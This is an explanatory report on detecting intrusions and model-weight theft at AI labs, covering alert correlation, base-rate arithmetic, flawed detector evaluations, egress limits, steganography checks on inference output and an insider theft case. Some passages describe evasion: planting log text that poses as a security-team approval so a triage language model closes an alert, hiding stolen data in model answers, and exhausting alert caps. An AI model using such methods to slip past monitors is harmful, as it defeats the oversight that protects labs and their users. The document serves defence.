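Each step of an intrusion may look only slightly odd, so detection software also looks for links between events, which security staff call correlation. A simple rule might raise an alert if the same account triggers three minor warnings within an hour. *Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* (2019) instead multiplies the probabilities of the connections along a path. Three connections that each have a probability of 1 in 50 score 3.9 apiece, too little for an alert in the earlier example, but together they have a probability of 1 in 125,000 and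 score 11.7. Long but harmless paths can also score highly, so it makes sense to compare a path with others of similar length.

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) combines a score of this kind with knowledge of what intruders want. The system searched 15 months of login records from the storage company Dropbox for lateral movement. It links two logins if the second starts from the machine where the first ended, no more than 24 hours later. It then checks whether the person switched to someone else's credentials and whether the path reached a machine that person had not used recently. If the logs clearly show both, Hopper raises an alert. Often the logs are unclear because several people used the same machine and any of them could have made the next login. In those cases, Hopper ranks the path by how rare it is and raises only as many of these alerts as the analysts have time to check.

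Logins show movement between machines but little of what happens inside them. A provenance graph adds that detail. *PIDSMaker* (2026) defines it as a network in which the points are programs, files and network connections, and the arrows are actions such as reading a file or sending data. Each arrow is marked with the time of the action. A stolen key might appear as a path from a downloaded document to the program it started, then to a script containing the key, and finally to a connection to the storage server. In ordinary logs, those steps could be thousands of entries apart.

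*TPPR* (2025) explains that an analyst can follow the arrows backwards from an alert to find how the intruder got in, or forwards to see what else the intruder affected. Software can also search the graph. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) describes two rule-based systems, HOLMES and SLEUTH. HOLMES looks for patterns based on ATT&CK techniques, while SLEUTH tags data and raises an alert when tagged data moves in a way that breaks a confidentiality or integrity rule. Other systems learn what normal graphs look like and flag deviations. All of these systems have to handle a lot of data, since a graph can grow to millions of points. A machine without a sensor also leaves a gap in the path.

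### One stolen account, step by step

A hypothetical lab has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, called eval-runner. It loads models and tests them overnight. An intruder has taken over a researcher's cloud workstation and found a key for eval-runner in one of her scripts. The lab has set its alert threshold at 10 and hidden a decoy among its checkpoints.

| Time | Event | Signature | Behaviour rule | Anomaly score | Tripwire |
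|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Eval-runner signs in from the workstation for the first time | No match | No match | 7.6, no alert | Silent |
| 02:16 | It lists every storage bucket (a container for files) | No match | Low-severity alert | 11.2, low-severity alert | Silent |
| 02:21 | It reads a checkpoint from a bucket it has never used | No match | No match | 12.9, high-severity alert | Silent |
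| 02:22 | It reads the next file in the folder, the decoy | No match | No match | No new alert | High-severity alert |

The sign-in raises no alert because the key is genuine and other researchers start tests from their own workstations. The detection system Hopper probably would not have flagged it either. At Dropbox, Ho and colleagues found about 42,000 logins in which employees legitimately switched to a service account, and they set Hopper to ignore them. Using the key outside the lab's cloud would have been riskier for the intruder. AWS has an alert for when an outside computer uses temporary credentials created on a customer's cloud machine.

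At 02:16, a rule fires because test accounts should not list all the lab's storage. The anomaly detector also raises an alert, because this account has never done so before. Both alerts are low severity because plenty of harmless programs list files. AWS likewise defaults to low severity for unusual listing, but to high severity for unusual behaviour associated with copying data out. The checkpoint then triggers a more serious alert, and the decoy removes most of the remaining doubt. No signatures match, because the intruder used ordinary tools from an ordinary address.

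The SIEM groups these alerts into one case because they involve the same key within eight minutes, and it phones the analyst on call. Her screen shows the key, the workstation and its owner, the buckets, and the reasons for each score. She follows the provenance graph back from the checkpoint to the copying program, then to the script with the key, then to a remote-control program that started two days earlier. She phones the researcher and learns that they were asleep at 02:14.

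The analyst uses EDR to isolate the workstation, which cuts it off from everything except the security team's tools. She also revokes the key and ends any open sessions, because revoking a key doesn't always end them. Then she follows the graph forwards to check whether any of the checkpoint left the network, and replaces every other key on the workstation. Revoking eval-runner's access also stops all the lab's overnight tests, so the lab might want a person to decide after a low-severity alert, but let software revoke access automatically when someone touches a decoy.

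If the researcher had really been running a test, the analyst would have closed the case. For the alert about outside computers, AWS lets customers create a rule that automatically archives future alerts from a trusted address. This saves work, but the rule also archives those alerts if an intruder later operates from that address.

A more careful intruder could have avoided every alert in the table. He might have waited until eval-runner was due to test the model he wanted, worked from one of the account's usual machines and read only the real checkpoint. He would then have done only what the account does every night.

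### Why a research cluster is hard to baseline

Eval-runner's regular activity made it easy to monitor, but much of the activity on a research cluster is irregular. Even at Dropbox, alerting on every login that involved a new combination of account and machines would have produced more than 24,000 alerts in 15 months. Ho and colleagues traced these logins to ordinary causes such as new employees, people back from long holidays and engineers repairing machines they rarely used.

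Dropbox could filter out its automated activity. Its security team approved about 30 combinations of account, source and destination as harmless, and these produced over 16 million logins. To qualify, a combination had to appear on at least half the days in the records and, on average, at least once an hour. A single two-day experiment would not qualify. Hopper also ignores single logins by accounts or from machines that are less than a week old. On a cluster that creates machines for each job and deletes them afterwards, that exemption could cover much of the activity, and an intruder's logins could go unnoticed.

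Large transfers cause a similar problem. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend alerting on large or continuous exports by default, but large internal copies are routine at a lab. The software therefore needs data on where each copy is going and which job requested it. Anthropic found that limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights forced it to work out how data normally left its network, which improved its detection and response.

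AI agents make the baseline even less reliable. On Linux, the Australian guide recommends logging the use of Python and of standard tools for transferring data and managing services, because intruders use them. Agents use them too. An agent investigating a failed training run might list storage buckets, read configuration files and restart services at three in the morning, much as an administrator or an intruder would. If it uses a researcher's account, its actions become part of the researcher's baseline, and an intruder who steals the account can do the same things without receiving a high score.

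Separate accounts for agents would help, especially if each job came with a record of its owner and purpose. Software could then flag an agent that lists all the lab's storage when its job is to test one model. This is harder for open-ended research, because nobody can write down in advance everything the agent will need. Legitimate access to the strongest models' weights is easier to define. With Anthropic's two-person approval rule, for instance, software can raise an alert whenever an account reads the weights without a matching approval, whether a person or an agent is using it.

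## Why are most alarms false, and can that be fixed?

On a busy network, most alerts are false even if the detector is very accurate. Attacks are so rare that false alarms from a tiny share of ordinary activity can far outnumber them. People tend to forget how rare attacks are when they judge how likely an alert is to be real, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes how this affects intrusion detection.

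### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a lab's systems record 10 million events a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector raises an alert for 90 per cent of the hostile events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.09 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of events that are hostile), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. In the example, b is one in a million, so b × d is tiny and precision depends mostly on f. Even if the detector caught every hostile event, its precision would rise only to 0.1 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

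| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |

At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take 833 hours to check, which is a day's work for more than 100 analysts.

Axelsson used a smaller example of a site with a few dozen computers, a million log entries a day and two intrusions that each affect ten entries. If the detector caught every intrusion, 66 per cent of alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2 per cent would be real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more harmless log entries and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. The numbers in both examples are assumptions, but the conclusion holds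 whenever attacks are a very small share of events.

False alerts also change how people respond to real ones. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills that most would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He also mentioned old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by mistake.

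### Ways to improve the odds

One remedy is to require two signals before raising an alert. If two detectors like the one above make their mistakes independently, both will flag 81 per cent of hostile events (0.9 × 0.9) and one in a million harmless ones (0.001 × 0.001). The lab then gets about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, a precision of about 45 per cent. It also misses nearly twice as many hostile events as before.

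Two real detectors are rarely independent, because the same harmless event often sets off both. An engineer who changes teams will log in to new machines, open new files and run new programs on the same morning. If 10 per cent of the first detector's false alerts also set off the second, 1,000 false alerts remain and precision falls to 0.8 per cent. Two detectors can also miss the same intrusion. If both rely on EDR records, they will both fail on a machine where the intruder has switched EDR off.

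An intrusion usually involves several events, and the defenders may need to catch only one. Suppose all 10 hostile events belong to the same intruder, and the lab raises its alert threshold until the detector catches only 30 per cent of hostile events but flags just one in a million harmless ones. The lab would get about 3 true alerts and 10 false ones. If detections were independent, the chance of catching at least one hostile event would be 97 per cent. But they may not be independent, because an intruder with a valid account and ordinary tools may avoid all 10 alerts for the same reason. The alert also has to come early enough to stop the theft.

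*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses another option, which is to wait for more evidence before acting on a signal. Waiting works better for a suspicious customer account than for someone who may be copying model weights.

A lab can also raise the base rate by monitoring a smaller set of events. If staff and programs read the weights 1,000 times a day and one of those reads is hostile, the original detector would produce on average 0.9 true alerts and 1 false one a day, a precision of 47 per cent. Precision is higher because the same detector has far fewer harmless events to misclassify. Tight limits on who may open the weights therefore make theft easier to detect as well as harder to carry out. However, this monitoring covers only the last part of an attack.

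### Why laboratory results did not carry over

In the few tests published at the time, every anomaly detector Axelsson examined had a false positive rate at least ten times his target. Signature detectors came closer, including the best one in a large test for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. But that test used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alerts did not rise, and Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had not changed between training and testing.

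Researchers kept using DARPA's data for years, along with a version made for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. Mahoney and Chan (2003) found that in many of DARPA's simulated attacks, a counter in the header of network packets had values that never appeared in the harmless training traffic. A detector could therefore score well by checking that counter, which would be useless on a real network. Tavallaee and colleagues (2009) found that about three-quarters of the KDD version's records were duplicates, so a detector could score well by recognising the same few attacks repeatedly.

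By 2010 there were many papers on learned anomaly detectors, but few companies used the detectors. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that finding attacks is harder than the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. Learning methods are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find attacks for which it has no examples. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can ruin a company. Normal traffic varies a great deal even within one network, and when a detector reports something unusual, an analyst still has to work out what it means.

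Poor evaluation methods remained common. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One was data snooping, which means developing a detector with information that nobody would have before deployment, such as which test events are attacks.

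Ho and colleagues report more encouraging results for Hopper, the Dropbox system for detecting lateral movement. It caught 94.5 per cent of more than 300 attack scenarios while raising fewer than nine alerts a day. That was about five alerts per million logins in a dataset of over 780 million, close to the rate the arithmetic implies is necessary. Hopper's narrow focus probably explains much of its success. However, almost all the attacks were simulated, and Hopper's designers tested it themselves at one company.

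### Provenance detectors under re-examination

Over the past decade, researchers have put much of their effort into provenance-based detectors, which search for attacks in graphs of programs, files and connections. Many papers reported nearly perfect results. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot et al., 2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework and concluded that they were not viable for practical use. The paper's own detector, Velox, was much simpler and often did as well or better.

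Part of the problem is how researchers count successes. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined a detector called ThreaTrace on DARPA data from 2018. Only 7 of its 994 alarms were for items on its own list of attack items, a precision of 0.7 per cent. ThreaTrace's usual scoring method gives 93.8 per cent for the same alarms, because it gives credit for attack items within two links of an alarm in the graph and ignores false alarms that close to an attack item. Being nearby means little, although such an alarm might still help an analyst find the attack. When Moon and colleagues checked another detector, they found that comparable harmless items were often close to attack items too.

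Of the nine published programs that Moon and colleagues inspected, four used the test's attack labels to choose a model or threshold. One of the four was Velox, which was designed to correct the field's mistakes. On one dataset, Velox scored 0.755 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of attack campaigns found, but it scored 0.423 without access to the labels. The two detectors in this comparison ranked the same either way, so the published results may still show which design is better while overstating how good it is.

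Moon and colleagues also explain why very low false positive rates are hard to achieve. Many of these detectors set their alert threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless activity. If the sample has N examples and conditions don't change, the next harmless example has a 1 in (N + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. A false positive rate of one in a million therefore requires about a million harmless examples. In one test, smaller samples raised the typical number of false positives from 2 to 464. Normal activity on a research cluster may change before a lab can collect enough examples.

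Simple methods can also match complicated ones. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned detectors with an allowlist that flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. At the chosen thresholds, the allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets. F1 is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. But the allowlist's precision was only 17.7 per cent on one dataset and 0.3 per cent on another. It would also miss intruders who use the tools already on a machine, as Volt Typhoon does.

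The same comparison shows why the AUC, a popular measure, can be misleading. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect detector scores 100. On one dataset, a detector called Magic had an AUC of 99.7 per cent but an average precision of only 0.6 per cent. Attack items nearly always outscored harmless ones, but there were so many harmless items that the small fraction with higher scores filled the top of the list. Guerra and colleagues did find one dataset, with much fuller records of commands and file names, on which their own more complex model clearly beat the other learned detectors. Better records may therefore help as much as a better model.

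### Detectors on real company machines

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five provenance detectors on data from two security services with about 15,000 users in total. Real machines were much less predictable than DARPA's. In the DARPA data, less than a fifth of the log entries were unfamiliar for over 96 per cent of programs. On the real machine used for comparison, that was true of only about 65 per cent of programs, and for about 20 per cent all the entries were unfamiliar.

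The researchers tested the detectors on two real attacks, one that hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency and one that stole information over a long period. The average AUC was 61 per cent for the mining attack and 57 per cent for the theft, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The thief had broken in before the detectors began learning, so their training data included the attack.

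Only a detector called Nodlink did well on both attacks, with AUCs above 92 per cent.

| Attack | Detected | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 86% | 18.5% | 27,244 | 39,830 | 41% |
| Information theft | 95% | 12.7% | 11 | 1,543 | 0.7% |

Nodlink had a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate on the theft than on the mining software, but its precision was nearly 60 times worse because the base rate of hostile activity was much lower. The mining software started thousands of processes, while the thief used only a handful. Someone copying model weights would probably look more like the thief.

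Setting a stricter threshold does not solve this. A detector called Orthrus raised 9 false alerts during the mining attack, but it found only 9 of 31,729 hostile items. On another machine, where new programs appeared every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23 per cent of harmless activity although there was no attack. One cause was an online meeting during which someone downloaded many images.

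Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25 per cent to 10 per cent by grouping similar programs and treating the common ones as harmless. Analysts could check one program from each group, which cut their work by two-thirds. However, an attack that repeats the same action many times might also look common, and the researchers say more research is needed on keeping real attacks visible.

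### What analysts see

Companies rarely share their alert data, so much of the field evidence comes from asking the people who handle alerts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 in security operations centres, the teams that monitor alerts. Participants confirmed that false positives were very common and that people had to check alerts by hand. The 99 per cent in the title reflects practitioners' perceptions, not a measured rate.

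For many of these alerts, the rule had correctly detected the activity it was looking for, but the activity had an innocent explanation, such as an administrator doing maintenance. A more accurate detector can't remove this kind of false alert, because an analyst needs information about the company rather than the event, such as who was on duty, what work they had planned and whether someone had approved it. For AI agents, the job records described earlier would supply some of that information automatically.

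Analysts make mistakes too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied 12 staff at a working operations centre and found that 83 per cent of their decisions about alarms were correct, although the staff rarely justified them correctly. A small study at one centre cannot establish a general error rate. The share of correct decisions can also mislead. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, someone who dismisses every alarm will be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

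Limiting the number of alerts can discard true ones. Moon and colleagues replayed old data with a cap of ten alerts in any rolling period. On one machine, earlier alerts had filled the quota, so the system discarded both true alerts. On another, the system detected both attack campaigns with a cap of ten but missed both with a cap of five. An intruder who knows about such a cap could also use it up with harmless activity that triggers alerts.

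### Commercial products

MITRE runs the best-known public tests of commercial detection products. Its staff imitate real attackers' techniques against each vendor's product and publish what the product detected and blocked. Vendors choose whether to take part, and MITRE doesn't rank them.

False positives have become a more important part of MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes a round in which MITRE added harmless background activity and counted the alerts it caused. Before that, a vendor could improve its results by making its product extremely sensitive. In the 2024 round, 19 vendors faced imitations of two kinds of ransomware and of North Korean malware. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*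 that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates.

Only 11 vendors took part in the round of evaluations that MITRE published in December 2025, and Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were not among them. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity in one of the tests, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker changed which outside login systems a company trusted, because it was too difficult to tell the attack from legitimate administration. Analysts have to make the same distinction when they investigate real alerts.

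CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its product achieved 100 per cent detection and no false positives in this round. That is a good result, but such a test can't show that a product has the very low false positive rate a large network needs. As a rule of thumb, if a product raises no false alerts on n harmless events, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). A clean result on 1,000 harmless events is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 false alerts a day in the opening example. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million harmless events without a false alert.

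MITRE's tests also differ from ordinary use. Forrester reports that after the first detection tests, vendors had a day to change settings and add rules before a retest. A lab's security team doesn't get a second attempt at the same intruder. The results are still useful for finding attack techniques that a product misses entirely, particularly if the lab compares scores from before and after the changes.

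### Handing triage to a language model

Many security companies now offer language models that do the first round of triage. A model can read an alert, look up the account and machine involved, decode a scrambled command and write a short explanation. Xiao and colleagues gave a model the scrambled commands from the mining attack, and it identified a known mining script and the attacker's server. They presented this as an example and did not measure how often it would work.

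This could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose a model reviews the 9 true and 10,000 false alerts from the opening example, closes 99 per cent of the false ones and passes on 95 per cent of the true ones. Analysts would receive about 109 alerts, which would take roughly nine hours to review instead of 833. Precision would rise to about 8 per cent, while the share of hostile events that reach an analyst would fall from 90 to 85.5 per cent. For half the remaining alerts to be real, the model would need to close more than 99.9 per cent of the false ones. If the model fails mainly on the stealthiest attacks, its miss rate for the intruders a lab fears most could be much higher than the 5 per cent average.

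*CyberSOCEval* (2025) is a benchmark that tests some of the skills involved, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, the model answers questions about what a malicious program did, based on a report from a sandbox, a closed environment for running suspicious software. In the other, it reads reports on attackers and works out their methods and targets. A question may have several correct answers. The stricter score counts a question only if the model picks all the correct answers and no others, while the Jaccard score gives partial credit. If the correct answers are A and C and the model picks A, C and D, it gets zero on the first score and two-thirds on the second.

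The models available in September 2025 were far from perfect on these questions, and extra reasoning time helped them less than it does in mathematics or programming. Models have improved considerably since then, so those results are a poor guide to current models. Long inputs are a more lasting problem for a lab that wants to run a small model on its own machines. Full prompts in the malware task reach 128,000 tokens, and *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives no scores on that task because its models had trained on no more than 8,000 tokens at a time.

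Even a perfect score on *CyberSOCEval* wouldn't show whether a model can do triage, which requires finding a few real attacks among thousands of false alarms, often without information about what the company's staff had planned. In the benchmark's malware task, the model is given the behaviour of a program already identified as suspicious and has to interpret it. Hugging Face used AI triage during a real attack in 2026, but one success can't show how many intrusions such a system would miss.

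The benchmark also doesn't test an adversary who plants text for the model to read. Logs contain text that an intruder can choose, such as file names, command options and the usernames in failed logins. An intruder could name a file so that it reads like a note from the security team saying the activity is an approved backup. Language models do not reliably distinguish data from instructions, so the model might close the alert. Ordinary detection rules have weaknesses, but a false note like this does not work on them. The intruder could also generate so much harmless text that the important log entry no longer fits in the model's prompt.

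A realistic trial would mix staged attacks into a company's normal alerts, let the attackers write whatever they liked into the logs, and count the real alerts that the model closed. Until a lab does this with its own data, it would be safer to let the model rank and explain alerts but not close the most important ones. Alerts from tripwires and the storage that holds the weights should be few enough for people to check by hand.

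## Can the theft of model weights be detected by its size?

Copying out a leading model's weights takes either a lot of bandwidth or a lot of time. A fast copy causes a surge in outgoing traffic, which software can measure without knowing what the traffic contains. A slow copy gives the lab longer to discover the intruder in some other way. Defenders have neither advantage when an intruder steals a password or a short document.

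### How long a copy takes

The time needed depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

time = parameters × bytes per parameter / transfer rate

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 TB.

| Transfer rate | 2 bytes per parameter (2 TB) | 1 byte (1 TB) | Half a byte (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
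| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 100 kB/s | 231 days | 116 days | 58 days |

Thirteen minutes is too short for most security teams to investigate an alert, so at that speed software would have to block the transfer by itself. At 100 kB/s, people have months to notice that something is wrong.

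Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. These limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights, and its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who has compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being discovered. It described many of its new controls as established practice but this one as more unusual and experimental. It may eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and it regards the egress controls as a step in that direction. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies.

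A limit on its own only delays the thief, and the lab still has to discover the theft before the copy is complete. If the lab's other defences have a 2 per cent chance of exposing an intruder each day, the chance of catching the intruder during the copy is about 0.02 per cent for a copy that takes 13 minutes, 21 per cent for one that takes 12 days and 90 per cent for one that takes 116 days. If the intruder is stealthier and the daily chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance over 116 days falls to 11 per cent. The lab therefore has to set its limit based on how long an intruder might stay hidden, and some stay hidden for more than 116 days.

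The limit must also be hard to change. An intruder with administrator privileges might be able to raise a limit set in software, which is one reason the draft SL5 standard calls for limits built into hardware.

### Why a lab can't simply close the tap

A lab that sells access to its models has to send the models' answers out of its network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the example of a service that sends out about 1 TB of text a day. That averages 11.6 MB/s, more than 100 times the lowest rate in the table. A lab could limit a research cluster to 100 kB/s, but not a service of that size.

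Limiting how much data each machine can send doesn't solve the problem either, because a large service runs on many machines. If 10,000 servers could each send 100 kB/s, together they could send 1 TB in 17 minutes. The lab therefore has to monitor total outbound traffic as well as each machine's.

Developers often shrink a model's weights by storing them with fewer bits per parameter, which makes the model cheaper to run but usually lowers its quality somewhat. Halving the size halves the time defenders have to detect the theft under a given limit on outbound data, so a lab should base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

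Copies of the weights also sit in cloud partners' data centres, where the lab may not control the network. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls, but the examples it lists don't include egress limits. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

### Checking the answers that leave

If a lab can't stop its models' answers from leaving, it can check whether the models produced them. An intruder who controls an inference server, a machine that runs the model for customers, could hide stolen data in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. Filters for strange text can miss the hidden data, but rerunning the model can reveal it, because hiding data changes some of the words the model would have chosen.

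A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one using random numbers. A starting value called the seed determines those numbers, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice and should get the same token. Under the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the lab logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample, and the security team investigates significant discrepancies.

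Checking an answer costs less than generating it, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can check all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass. The lab also needs to check only part of its traffic. If answers average 2 kB, 1 TB of text a day is 500 million answers. If 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, a random sample of 0.02 per cent of all answers would include 1,000 of these on average.

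Honest reruns don't always produce the same tokens. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can change slightly when a chip adds the same numbers in a different order, as it may when it is busier. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could vary in this way. The verification server therefore estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and a small amount of numerical noise, and flags those that were too unlikely.

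An intruder who wants to avoid these flags can choose only among the tokens that the server would accept. This puts a ceiling on how much data an answer can carry:

bits hidden in an answer ≤ sum over its tokens of log₂(number of acceptable choices)

A position in the answer can't carry any hidden data if only one token is acceptable there, but a choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit. If 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average is 0.02 bits per token. A free choice among 130,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits.

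Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that hidden data could make up less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper bound for an intruder who avoids being flagged, and they expect real leaks to be slower. They leave open whether specially chosen prompts could allow more variation than the ordinary ones they tested.

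The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server and its logs are trustworthy, even though the intruder controls the inference server.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the lab will check.
- Every outgoing message answers a logged prompt.
- The intruder has no other way out, such as physical theft or signals hidden in the timing of messages.

A state-backed group that had compromised the inference server would probably also attack the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping that server largely disconnected from other systems, and say their method cannot protect weights on its own.

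### From suspicious tokens to a usable alarm

The paper gives two false positive rates for its main result, 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. Even the lower rate would mean 100 false flags for every million honest tokens. No security team could investigate each one, so the lab has to combine evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues left the method to whoever deploys the system.

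Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest approach, raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. This gave a false alarm within 250 answers in at least 98 per cent of honest test runs, and it missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

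Their alternative looks at whole answers. Simply counting answers with a mismatch would be nearly useless, because 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The new method gives more weight to mismatches where the leading tokens were not close to a tie, since rounding is less likely to explain those. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

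new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The term q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score, and the method sets it using only earlier answers. If q is 10 per cent and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. In honest traffic, the score has no tendency to rise. If an attack made 40 per cent of answers suspicious, the score would typically pass the alarm threshold of 200 after about 19 answers.

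The full method averages seven such scores, each of which defines a suspicious mismatch differently. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs. That guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts resemble those used to estimate q. A lab that releases a new model or attracts a different kind of customer may have to estimate q again.

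Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Intruders who knew it were harder to catch. At the highest leak rates tested, the monitor caught all of them on two models but almost none on the other two within 250 answers. It caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the earlier paper's main result.

The highest rate tested on that model was about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need nearly three years to steal a 1 TB model, even using every answer from a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Slowing the leak therefore protects model weights much better than it protects small secrets.

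### Ideas have no size to measure

Algorithmic secrets have the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these secrets lack a natural "size defense". Some take up tens of thousands of lines of code, but they found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect.

A RAND report lists 44 ways to steal an AI lab's secrets. The experts consulted for the report repeatedly named human intelligence operations as the most serious threat. Employees can also give away secrets by accident in conversations or conference talks, which produce no network traffic for the lab to inspect.

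Linwei Ding's theft from Google left more evidence than a conversation would have, but it was far too small for a bandwidth limit to matter. The stolen files covered Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Prosecutors alleged in a 2025 indictment that he had uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. At trial they cited more than 500 files and presented over 2,000 pages of material. If 1,000 files averaged 1 MB each, uploading them at 100 kB/s would have taken under three hours.

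The original indictment, from March 2024, describes how Google found out. Ding had first copied material into new documents, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, Google noticed that he had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched the records it had kept of his past network activity only after it learned, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

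Ding had founded that company, Zhisuan, while working at Google. According to Mint, he circulated a document saying Zhisuan could "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Another Chinese company, Rongshu, had earlier offered him a job as chief technology officer. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. His prison sentence for the thefts, just under a year, was still longer than the standard range of zero to six months. The judge also fined him $25,000, ordered him to repay over $189,000 and imposed two years of supervision after his release, according to Business Today's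 *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What insider detection can look for

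Ding had permission to use the files he stole, so opening them would not necessarily have looked suspicious. The files' destination and the overall pattern of his behaviour were more useful signs.

| Sign | What Ding did | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work files go to a personal account | Uploaded files for almost a year | A careless backup |
| Someone's badge and computer appear in different places | Had an intern use his badge in California while he was in China | Remote access through another country |
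| An employee has an undisclosed outside role | Negotiated with one company and founded another | A side project that seemed too minor to report |
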